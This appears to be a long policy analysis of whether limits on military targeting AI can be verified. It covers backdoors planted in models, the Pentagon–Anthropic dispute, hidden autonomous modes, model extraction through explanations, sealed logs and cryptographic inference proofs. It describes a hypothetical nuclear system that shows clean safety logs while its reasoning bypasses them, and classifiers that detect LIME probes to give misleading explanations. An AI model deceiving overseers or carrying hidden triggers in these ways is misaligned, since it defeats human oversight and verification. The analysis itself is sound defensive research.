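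Other researchers doubt that attackers can hide backdoors so well by realistic means. Many attacks work by poisoning, which means slipping mislabelled examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning can't give the attacker a cryptographic advantage. The model can learn the trigger rule only from the poisoned examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. Suppose the planted backdoor misses 2 per cent of triggered inputs and fires on 1 per cent of the others. If half the inputs are triggered, the defender's copy will be wrong about

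$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.015$$

or 1.5 per cent of them.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when learning it was as hard as a known cryptographic problem, because the model couldn't learn the rule either.

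This result helps against intruders who can only poison the labels of training data. It helps less against suppliers, because they can choose the random numbers or write the weights directly, and Kaneko's proof covers neither method. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which may not be available until after an incident. The proof covers identifying the trigger but not detecting that one exists.

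The random-number construction may also be hard to use in practice. Developers usually train every layer of a modern network, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that this backdoor would survive such training. They call their result a proof of concept. An enemy would also have to get a precise trigger through a camera. Delivering a trigger to a language model is easier, because the text of an intercepted message can arrive exactly as the enemy wrote it.

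The theorem means that a clean inspection can't rule out an undetectable backdoor unless the reviewer has some other reason to think that the supplier was honest or that this kind of network can't contain one. It doesn't show that anyone could hide such a backdoor in a current targeting model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude shows that a government may distrust a model it has bought and tested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon then demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic accepted most changes but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance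 of Americans. In March 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

In a memorandum setting out the government's case, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Thayer (2026) also supports the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of its product.

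Anthropic replied that it can't access, change or shut down a model after delivery, and can't see what the Pentagon types into it. The model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The usage limits exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means to enforce them.

The California court accepted this evidence, which the government had not rebutted, and set aside one of the designations on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that the government's record did not describe how a backdoor would technically work. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company.

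A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" during oral argument. This designation rests on a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers a supplier who manipulates how a product works, even with good intentions. Anthropic had said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits the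 government dislikes.

The backdoor theorem weakens part of each side's case. Anthropic's evidence covered what it can do after delivery, but a supplier could plant a backdoor during training and would then only need to get a trigger into the input. Tests before deployment might not find the backdoor. Any supplier could do this, so the possibility of a hidden backdoor is no reason to exclude Anthropic and buy a similar model from a competitor. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

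On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until then, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

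## Could a foreign inspector verify limits on military AI by examining the system?

No treaty gives one country's inspectors the right to examine another's targeting software, and the instrument that UN experts will draft in 2027 and 2028 may not either. But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support or are open to negotiating binding rules for autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). If a treaty also covered decision support, its members would want to check that the others were complying, and the most direct way would be to send inspectors to examine the software.

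### Four possible limits

What an inspector would have to look at depends on what the treaty limits.

| Possible limit | What the inspector would need to see | What an explanation of an output would show |
|---|---|---|
| Software may propose only certain types of target | Every type that the software in use can propose | Why it proposed one target, not what else it could propose |
| No attack without a person's approval | Every route from a recommendation to a weapon | Nothing about the routes |
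| A minimum review time for each target | Times and staffing from real operations | Nothing about the time spent |
| No AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons | The links between warning, advice and launch systems | How the software read a signal, not where its output goes |

A limit on target types might follow the ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons and allow only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not the walled building. Sari (2026) expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of target in more kinds of places, which would make such a limit more important. An inspector could test the software on 1,000 randomly chosen images of buildings. If it proposed none of them, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that it proposes fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such buildings, since

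$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

That result would be stronger evidence than any number of explanations of why the software proposed particular tanks. But it would apply only to the software on that machine, in that mode and on that kind of image.

If a treaty requires human approval, the inspector has to establish that an officer's refusal stops the attack and that no other route to the weapon bypasses the officer. The inspector doesn't need to know why the system produced an output such as 0.9.

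An inspector can check that reviewers meet a minimum review time during a visit, but the host could follow the rule for those few days and ignore it afterwards. An inspector may learn more from staffing figures than from the software. Suppose a treaty requires five minutes for each target, and a unit with four reviewers working eight hours a day approves 1,000 targets in a day. The reviewers had 32 hours between them, or less than two minutes for each target, so the unit broke the rule. The inspector could work this out without seeing the model, but would need accurate figures for targets and staff.

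Nuclear command is the most secret of the four areas. Fujimoto and Benz note that an American command strategy that relies on AI to analyse information for commanders also includes plans to integrate nuclear command and communications. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a computer's report of five American missiles as a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. An inspector would want to know whether an officer in Petrov's position could still overrule the machine, which depends on procedures and training as much as on code. Fujimoto and Benz also imagine a nuclear command system that displays perfect logs of its safety checks while its actual reasoning bypasses those checks. An explanation from such a system would mislead both the inspector and the host's own officers.

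### How inspectors told two missiles apart

Inspectors solved a similar problem when they used neutrons to tell the Soviet SS-20 missile from the SS-25. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20, which carried three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, which carried one. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure the two governments agreed on.

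1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured the neutrons coming from canisters at an SS-20 base and an SS-25 base. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
2. On later visits, inspectors measured only the outside of each canister. Both sides recorded and processed the data.
3. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile passed. If not, the host had to open the canister.
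4. In either case, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have the host open it.

The method worked because the number of warheads affects the neutrons outside the canister, whatever the host says about the missile. The random opening gave some protection against a host that tried to disguise a reading. The method also had to be quick, because each inspection lasted at most 24 hours and involved no more than ten inspectors.

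A neutron count reveals little about how a warhead works, but more detailed measurements can reveal its design. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, in which a sealed instrument takes the detailed measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and displays only a green light for a match or a red light for a mismatch. The inspector learns whether the object has the agreed property without seeing the measurement. Both sides must be able to trust the instrument, since the host fears that it might leak the measurement and the inspector fears that someone might have rigged it to show green.

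The INF Treaty applied the same principle at a missile factory. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Inspectors under New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, used neutron detectors to confirm that objects were not nuclear (*New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*, 2018).

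### Why software is different

An information barrier for targeting software might check the program and show a green light if the code required approval for every attack. Even if engineers could build one, the inspector would still need to know that the program being checked was the one the army uses.

Unlike a missile, software can be copied as often as a state likes, so the state could show an inspector a compliant version in the capital and run another at the front. Deleting a model in front of witnesses also proves little, because the government can restore it from a backup within hours. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated all the missiles they had declared under the INF Treaty by the summer of 1991, and neither could have rebuilt them overnight.

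Inspecting the hardware would also reveal little, because the same armed drone can attack under remote control or by itself, and only the control software differs (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). Inspectors could check a ban on all armed drones more easily, by looking for bomb bays and for mounting points under the wings, but about 40 countries already have armed drones and are unlikely to give them up. Altmann, a physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone can't attack autonomously. Armed forces would regard an inspection of the control software as far too intrusive, and they could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. They may not even need an upload, since autonomy may be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon (Kallenborn 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*).

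In a decision-support system, the setting might be the threshold above which a building appears on the target list, or an option that automatically approves every recommendation scored above 0.9. The host also chooses the machine, the data and the cases for the demonstration. Even if the host allowed full access to the weights, the inspector could miss a well-hidden backdoor.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes a way to reduce how much of a military system an inspector must examine. It divides the system's subsystems, such as sensing, navigation, targeting and firing, into two kinds of zone. Quarantine zones stay secret, and inspectors assume that AI controls everything in them. Verification zones are open to inspection and contain the functions that a treaty reserves for people. If the firing subsystem accepts commands only from a human console, and both are in a verification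 zone, the inspector doesn't have to understand the secret targeting model. If a command can reach the firing subsystem from a quarantine zone, the weapon fails the inspection.

This avoids the need for an explanation, and it suits a drone that carries its own weapon. It helps less with the walled building, because the model's output goes to an officer, who may telephone the coordinates to a pilot, so people are already involved between the score and the bomb. Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, would also have passed, because a person approved each target after about twenty seconds. Under the proposal, an inspector could confirm that a human console exists and that nothing bypasses it, but not how carefully anyone uses it. The host could also change the wiring or the code later.

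Special chips inside a weapon might keep checking compliance after the inspectors have gone. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that a state could switch off chips that only report and break its promise at any moment. The arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped reporting. Chips that enforced a rule would give a stronger guarantee, but somebody would first have to turn the rule into something a chip can check. That might be possible for a rule that no signal reaches the weapon without a signed approval, but not for a rule that the officer must exercise judgement.

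### What an explanation gives away

A host might offer explanations as a compromise, so that the inspector could see why the software scored certain buildings highly without receiving the model. But explanations can reveal the model itself. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed this for gradients, which many heatmaps are based on.

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

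$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

The gradient of this model is the list of its weights, *w*₁ to *w_d*, so anyone who sees the exact gradient for one case has the whole model.

Milli and colleagues also proved that an attacker can recover the weights of a network with one hidden layer by querying its gradients, under certain assumptions about those weights. Each unit in the layer is either on or off for a given input, and the gradient stays constant until a unit switches. The attacker moves along a line of inputs and searches for the points where the gradient jumps. Each jump reveals one unit's weights except for their sign, which further queries determine. The number of queries depends on the number of hidden units, not on the size of the input image.

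In one set of experiments, a copy of a small network that read handwritten digits reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. For two larger networks that classified small colour photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image, as some heatmap software does, gave practically no protection against copying.

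These networks were much smaller than a modern targeting model, and an inspector would probably see a few dozen printed heatmaps instead of exact numbers for inputs they chose. A host could limit the leak by choosing the inputs and withholding the exact numbers. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, describes a later method that trains a copy of a model from gradient explanations without the original training data. The risk grows with every query, and an inspector needs many queries to check anything thoroughly.

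The most informative explanations of targeting software are also the most useful to the people it is meant to find. The inspector's own army would learn from them which cues to avoid, just as an enemy would from a captured screen. If it also had a rough copy of the model, it could test designs for a headquarters until one scored below the threshold. A neutron reading did not have this drawback, because knowing that a canister held one warhead did not help anyone defend against the missile.

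Another problem is that checking whether the software is right may expose confidential data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that assesses an employee's fitness for work from medical records. A physician has to judge the assessment, and doing so may expose the records. Similarly, an inspector would need the intercepted messages to judge whether the walled building is really a headquarters, and might learn from them whose radios the host can listen to.

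### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to rule out cheating may also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. Governments could avoid the cost of an arms race if each let the other see enough to rule out cheating, but often no deal is both transparent enough for the monitoring state and safe enough for the monitored state.

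Their model shows how much detection a deal requires. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a state will keep a deal that has no inspections if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)] \times S \;\geq\; \lambda G - k$$

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side's own spies and satellites detect an attempt. *S* is the extra value the deal creates, *G* is what the cheating state would gain by arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from ending the deal, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

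Suppose *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. The deal holds if 2 + 8*τ* is at least 5, so the other side must detect at least 37.5 per cent of attempts to cheat. If cheating costs nothing, the required detection rate rises to 50 per cent.

Software could be an even harder case, because a state that has already written an autonomous mode may need only to switch it on. *λ* would then be close to 1 and *k* close to 0. With the same *S* and *G*, no chance of detection would be high enough to deter cheating, because the cheating would succeed before anyone could respond. This applies the model beyond its assumptions, since Coe and Vaynman assume that arming is gradual. The conclusion also depends on a large *G*. If switching modes brought an advantage worth only 8, the state would gain less by cheating than it would lose with the deal, even without monitoring. Limits on AI should therefore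 be most stable where breaking them brings little military benefit, which may not be where people most want them.

When *τ* is too low, the state could admit inspectors to raise it, but would have to consider what else they might learn. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had in store, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". But the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through espionage. In the first round of INF talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept such inspections of its own factories. The later proposal covered fewer sites and would have let the Soviet Union hide some violations, but American officials thought it good enough.

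*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties of a technology affect how severe the conflict between verification and secrecy is. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't, they need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, because deeper integration lets inspectors see more secrets unrelated to the treaty. Targeting software presents both problems. A model that detects trucks can serve a port authority or an artillery brigade, and inspecting a system like Maven could expose every intelligence source that feeds it.

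An international body could inspect the system and report only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the conflict in principle, but both sides would have to trust the body to report cheating and keep everything else secret. In the 1990s, the United States reportedly penetrated the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made it look as if Iraq was hiding weapons it no longer had.

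Better technology may not make these limits verifiable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) discusses monitoring the computers that train advanced AI, but much of its argument also applies to targeting software. Analytic software that detects violations can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data, including data that an inspector collected years earlier. The host therefore shares less, which increases doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. Daley wants monitoring that keeps evidence of compliance separate from everything else and lets the host check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. It is unclear whether anyone can build a system like this that works against a hostile state.

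How much doubt to accept remains a political decision. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from seismological calculations. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

### Can a limit work without full verification?

Many people doubt that states can verify limits on military AI. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", although Altmann notes that it also recommended looking for ways to verify it. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* warns that software is easily leaked or stolen. NIPP, an American think tank, expects China to sign agreements on military AI and then cheat. If that is right, the United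 States would gain little from a treaty unless it could detect the cheating.

Other writers accept that verification will be poor and still want rules. ICRAC's *Working Paper #2* (2018), from a network of academics who campaign for robot arms control, also calls it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option. It still recommends that states first declare that they will forgo fully autonomous weapons, to establish a norm and gain time for more detailed limits. *AI and Arms Control* calls a ban on all military AI infeasible but says limits on specific uses have potential, and it cites the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a great success. Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, under which verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Small violations may go unnoticed, but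 uncertainty about being caught may be enough to deter a state from cheating.

Kallenborn would look for violations on the battlefield instead of in the laboratory. Weapons that react faster than a person could, or hundreds of drones that adapt together to events, are probably autonomous. Investigators can also examine wreckage. A drone with no means of receiving commands very likely operated by itself, while one with no AI chip probably did not. But such evidence would seldom help with decision support, because a bomb crater looks the same whether an officer studied the file for an hour or for twenty seconds.

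Both sides of this argument can cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned germ weapons since 1975 without a formal verification system. More than 180 states have joined, and no government openly defends having such weapons, which suggests that a norm can survive without inspectors. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Fujimoto and Benz blame the lack of verification on the number of governments and companies involved, the global spread of research skills and the peaceful uses of most of the research. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. Daley adds that talks on verification also failed because of political disputes, including over commercial secrecy and export controls.

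The Biological Weapons Convention is probably a less hopeful precedent for military AI than its supporters would like. Biological weapons are slow, hard to aim and dangerous to the side that uses them, so most armies gave up little by renouncing them. Targeting software is useful every day, and the pressure to ignore a review period would be greatest in the first hours of a war. Formal verification provisions in a treaty are no guarantee either. No state has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

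Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI researchers should help invent new ways to verify limits. They accept that it may be too early for treaties and see a role for confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information. They want states to agree on definitions of prohibited capabilities and on which parts of a system inspectors may see, such as weights, code, training data or logs. They also propose studying whether the computing power behind military AI predicts its risks. If it does, inspectors could measure computing power, as they once measured neutrons.

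Computing power would be a poor measure of compliance with the four limits described here. The same computer can run the same model with or without an officer's approval, and the length of the officer's review doesn't affect how much computing power is used. The work on definitions looks more promising, especially if states test the results together. Altmann points to joint exercises in which countries have tried out methods of verifying nuclear disarmament before any treaty required them. Two governments could do the same with a mock targeting system. One would hide an automatic approval mode in some of the trials, and the other's inspectors would have a few days to find it. The trials would show how often inspectors missed the hidden mode, how often they reported one that wasn't there, and how much else they learned about the host's system.

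## What can be verified without explaining the model?

Many of the claims a defence ministry may make about a targeting system do not concern the model's reasons, such as that the software is wrong less than once in a thousand times, that an officer approved every strike, or that the version in the field is the one the ministry's lawyers reviewed. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. They add that some important claims cannot be judged this way.

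### Testing

Reviewers can measure how often a model is wrong without knowing why. They collect cases with known answers, run the model on each one and count the errors. If 3,000 independent trials produce no errors, the reviewers can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 0.1 per cent, because a model with that error rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 3,000 without an error (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That still allows about one error in 1,000 recommendations, or about one a day at the pace Maven reportedly reached at the start of the war with Iran. The upper bound after *n* trials without an error is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. If the 3,000 trials had produced three errors, the bound would rise to about 0.26 per cent.

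The bound holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 100 photographs of each of 30 sites. A model that recognises a site from one angle will probably recognise it from the next, so in the worst case the test counts as only 30 trials, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. A supplier can also repeat a test until it produces no errors. With a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, about one run in twenty will have no errors, so a supplier who runs the test ten times without saying so has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one such result. Reviewers should choose the cases and run the test themselves.

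The bound fails when the field differs from the test range. Suppose only three of the 3,000 test buildings were walled schools, and the model classified all three correctly. A model that misclassified 63 per cent of walled schools would still have a 5 per cent chance of classifying three correctly. In a town where one building in ten is a walled school, the overall error rate could be more than 6 per cent, or sixty times the bound. Reviewers who expected such a town could add more walled schools to the test, but an enemy will look for cases they left out. Random tests also can't rule out a backdoor, and their results may no longer apply once the supplier retrains the model.

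Reviewers can test the officers together with the software. If officers reject all of 59 wrong recommendations planted in an exercise, reviewers can be 95 per cent confident that the officers would reject at least 95 per cent of such errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. This measures oversight directly, but people may be more careful when they know it is a test. Airport scanners avoid this problem by occasionally inserting fake images of weapons into real X-ray images. An army that did the same with targets would need a very reliable way to remove the fakes before anyone attacked them.

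Testing is most useful to national reviewers, who have time and access. It also gives operators the predictability that Wood values more than explanations. Foreign inspectors can run the same tests, but only on the software they are given.

### Sealed logs

To establish what happened in a particular attack, investigators need a record they can trust, because tests show only how a system and its officers usually behave. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a working paper for ICRAC, proposes a method, designed for remotely operated weapons, that lets a state keep its records secret but prevents it from changing them later.

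1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video view that includes the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a device computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because its hardware and software are open to everyone.
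3. The state keeps the record. Inspectors visit periodically and collect only the hashes and times, which the treaty body stores.
4. If someone disputes an attack, the state produces the record. The treaty body hashes it again and compares the result with the stored hash.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Mittelsteadt gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words become a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string, or find a different text that gives the same string.

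A similar box on the weapon receives the hash from the console and records when the weapon fires. If the weapon fired before the console's order, or never received the hash, that order did not cause it to fire.

Suppose an army adapts this design to decision support and seals the following log for the walled building.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The screen shows the building, its score of 0.9 and the database entry |
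| 14:02:30 | The officer presses "approve" |
| 14:09:05 | An aircraft releases a bomb |

Suppose the building that was struck turns out to be a school, the state opens the log, and the hash matches. Investigators then know that someone logged in as the officer approved the strike after 20 seconds, and that nobody has changed the record since. They don't know whether the officer exercised judgement, because an officer who had studied the building the evening before would leave the same log as one who approves everything. They may not even be sure who gave the approval. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They also want commanders to have enough information to decide "without relying on machine assessment". A log can show that this information was on the screen, but not whether the commander considered it.

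Many logs together can reveal more. Suppose that one recommendation in twenty is wrong and that an attentive officer notices half of the wrong ones, and so refuses one recommendation in forty. The chance that this officer would approve 400 in a row is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{40}\right)^{400} \approx 0.00004$$

or about one in 25,000. A log with 400 approvals and no refusals would therefore be strong evidence that the officer was not really checking, although no single entry in it proves anything.

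The stored times alone would help the treaty body check compliance with a minimum review time, because they show how quickly each console issued approvals. Gubrud and Altmann expect that anyone who stole the hashes would get only "strings of gibberish". But the stored times would also show how busy a unit had been, which a state at war may want to hide.

Sealing a record shows that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that it was true to begin with. A state could feed false video to the console or attack with weapons it had never registered. It could also claim to have lost the record, although a treaty could count a missing record as a violation. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, therefore propose combining the records with routine inspections and each state's own intelligence.

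Sealed logs are most useful to a state's own investigators, who can open any record. A foreign inspector can open one only if the state agrees. The logs don't help an operator judge a target, though they may later protect an officer whose superiors deny having seen a warning.

### Is the approved software the software in use?

Mittelsteadt also proposes using hashes to detect changes in software. After an inspection, the inspector hashes the code and keeps only the hash, not a copy of the code. If the hash is different on the next visit, someone has changed the code. A device on the system could also send out a new hash at intervals. A similar comparison could address the Pentagon's worry that Anthropic might alter Claude after delivery, but not its worry about a backdoor planted during training.

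Legitimate updates are a problem for this method because they also change the hash. The dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike would have required dozens of new inspections. Mittelsteadt's "checkpoint", a small program that every command to the weapon has to pass through, could reduce the work. For example, it might accept coordinates from an AI system but reject an order to fire from anything except a human console. An inspector could read the whole checkpoint, hash it, and ignore updates to the rest of the system. But Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the parts of current systems may be too closely connected to separate, and that the checkpoint could slow the systems down.

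A dishonest host could also hash the approved program but run a different one. Attestation is meant to prevent this.

1. The chip's manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside each chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads.
3. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, so that the host can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number together. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

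Attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded the approved software. It does not show whether the software is any good, where its output goes, or what the host's other machines are running. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation also shifts trust to the chip vendor's master keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as power use.

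A national reviewer checking whether a field unit has installed the approved version may accept that. A foreign inspector will find it harder to accept, because the host owns the machine and can take it apart in a laboratory. If the manufacturer is in the host's country, the government may also be able to demand its keys.

Mittelsteadt also suggests monitoring the faint radio waves that computers emit as they run code. A sensor could be trained to recognise the pattern of the approved software and report any departure from it. In research funded by DARPA, a similar method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. But emissions also change as circuits age, and near power lines or jammers. The sensor might also miss small but important changes to the software. For example, if the score a building needs to enter the target list were lowered from 0.9 to 0.5, only one number would change,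 and the computer would run nearly the same instructions as before.

### Proving that a committed model produced an output

Cryptography makes it possible to check a model's output without trusting a chip manufacturer. The model's owner publishes a commitment to the model, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each input and output, the owner produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gives that output for that input. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

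It may seem odd that someone could check a calculation without repeating it. An old method for checking matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, shows how this is possible. Suppose the owner claims that multiplying the matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. The verifier picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about a trillion steps, but this test takes about 300 million. With whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime near 2³¹, a *C* with even one wrong entry passes at most about once in two billion tries. Modern proof systems extend this idea to every step of a model's computation and add random masking so that the verifier learns nothing about the weights.

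These proofs have become practical for large models only recently. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes another system and compares it with FlashProve. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) times an older system, zkLLM. The table counts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

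| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters (16.15 billion used for each token) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

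A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. According to Song, a FlashProve proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal system takes to read the prompt. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one new token. Sable checks the whole reply, but each of its proofs reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

A headquarters could easily afford these proofs. Solberg estimates that a proof covering 4,096 tokens would cost 6.4 cents. If each of 1,000 target files were that long, proving all the recommendations would cost $64 and take one graphics processor about 26 hours.

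A more serious difficulty is that Sable and FlashProve both produce proofs about a version of the model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary AI software rounds its results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which the processor adds numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 produced the same next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions. An army would have to use the rewritten version in the field for the proof to apply.

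Song's system instead checks random samples of the original model's computation and allows for rounding. But with its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also checks only part of the computation, a path through the network. A verifier can check its proofs in about 12 milliseconds, but they disclose the weights along that path.

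For the walled building, a proof would show that the committed model gives 0.9 for a particular file. It would not show that the file was genuine, that the officer saw that score, or that the army didn't use a different model and run the committed one afterwards. A sealed log could partly address this by recording the file and the score at the time of the decision, so that a later proof could show that the committed model gives that score for that file. The model could still contain a backdoor, and the proof would then correctly certify the output the attacker wanted.

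Foreign inspectors would benefit most from these proofs because they are the verifiers least likely to receive the model. National reviewers who hold the weights can instead rerun the model on the logged input, provided the log includes the random settings and enough detail about the software and hardware.

### A proven explanation can still mislead

The same cryptography can also be used to check how an explanation was produced. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves that the owner of a secret model ran LIME correctly. LIME explains an output by running the model on altered copies of the input. Without such a proof, a dishonest owner could, for example, explain a different model from the one that made the decision, or repeat the random sampling until it produced a harmless explanation.

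ExpProof prevents both. The owner commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number. The person asking for the explanation supplies another random number, and the two numbers determine the altered inputs, so neither side can choose them. The owner then proves the model's output for each altered input. Solving LIME's fitting problem inside a proof would be slow, so the owner supplies a solution and proves that it is very close to the best one.

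In the main experiments, a proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kB. The models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, the other models combined five or six decision trees, and the data had 14 to 23 input features. Each explanation used 300 altered inputs. Explaining a single recommendation this way would mean proving the outputs for 300 target files of 4,096 tokens, which would take one processor more than five hours at Sable's speed for batches of four.

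Even a perfect proof of this kind does not make the explanation faithful. The biased classifiers that Slack and colleagues built detected LIME's artificial inputs and applied a harmless rule to them. An owner could commit to such a classifier and run LIME on it exactly as specified. ExpProof would correctly certify the result, because LIME does give that answer for that model. The proof does not cover the model's design or LIME's use of artificial inputs, which together make the explanation misleading.

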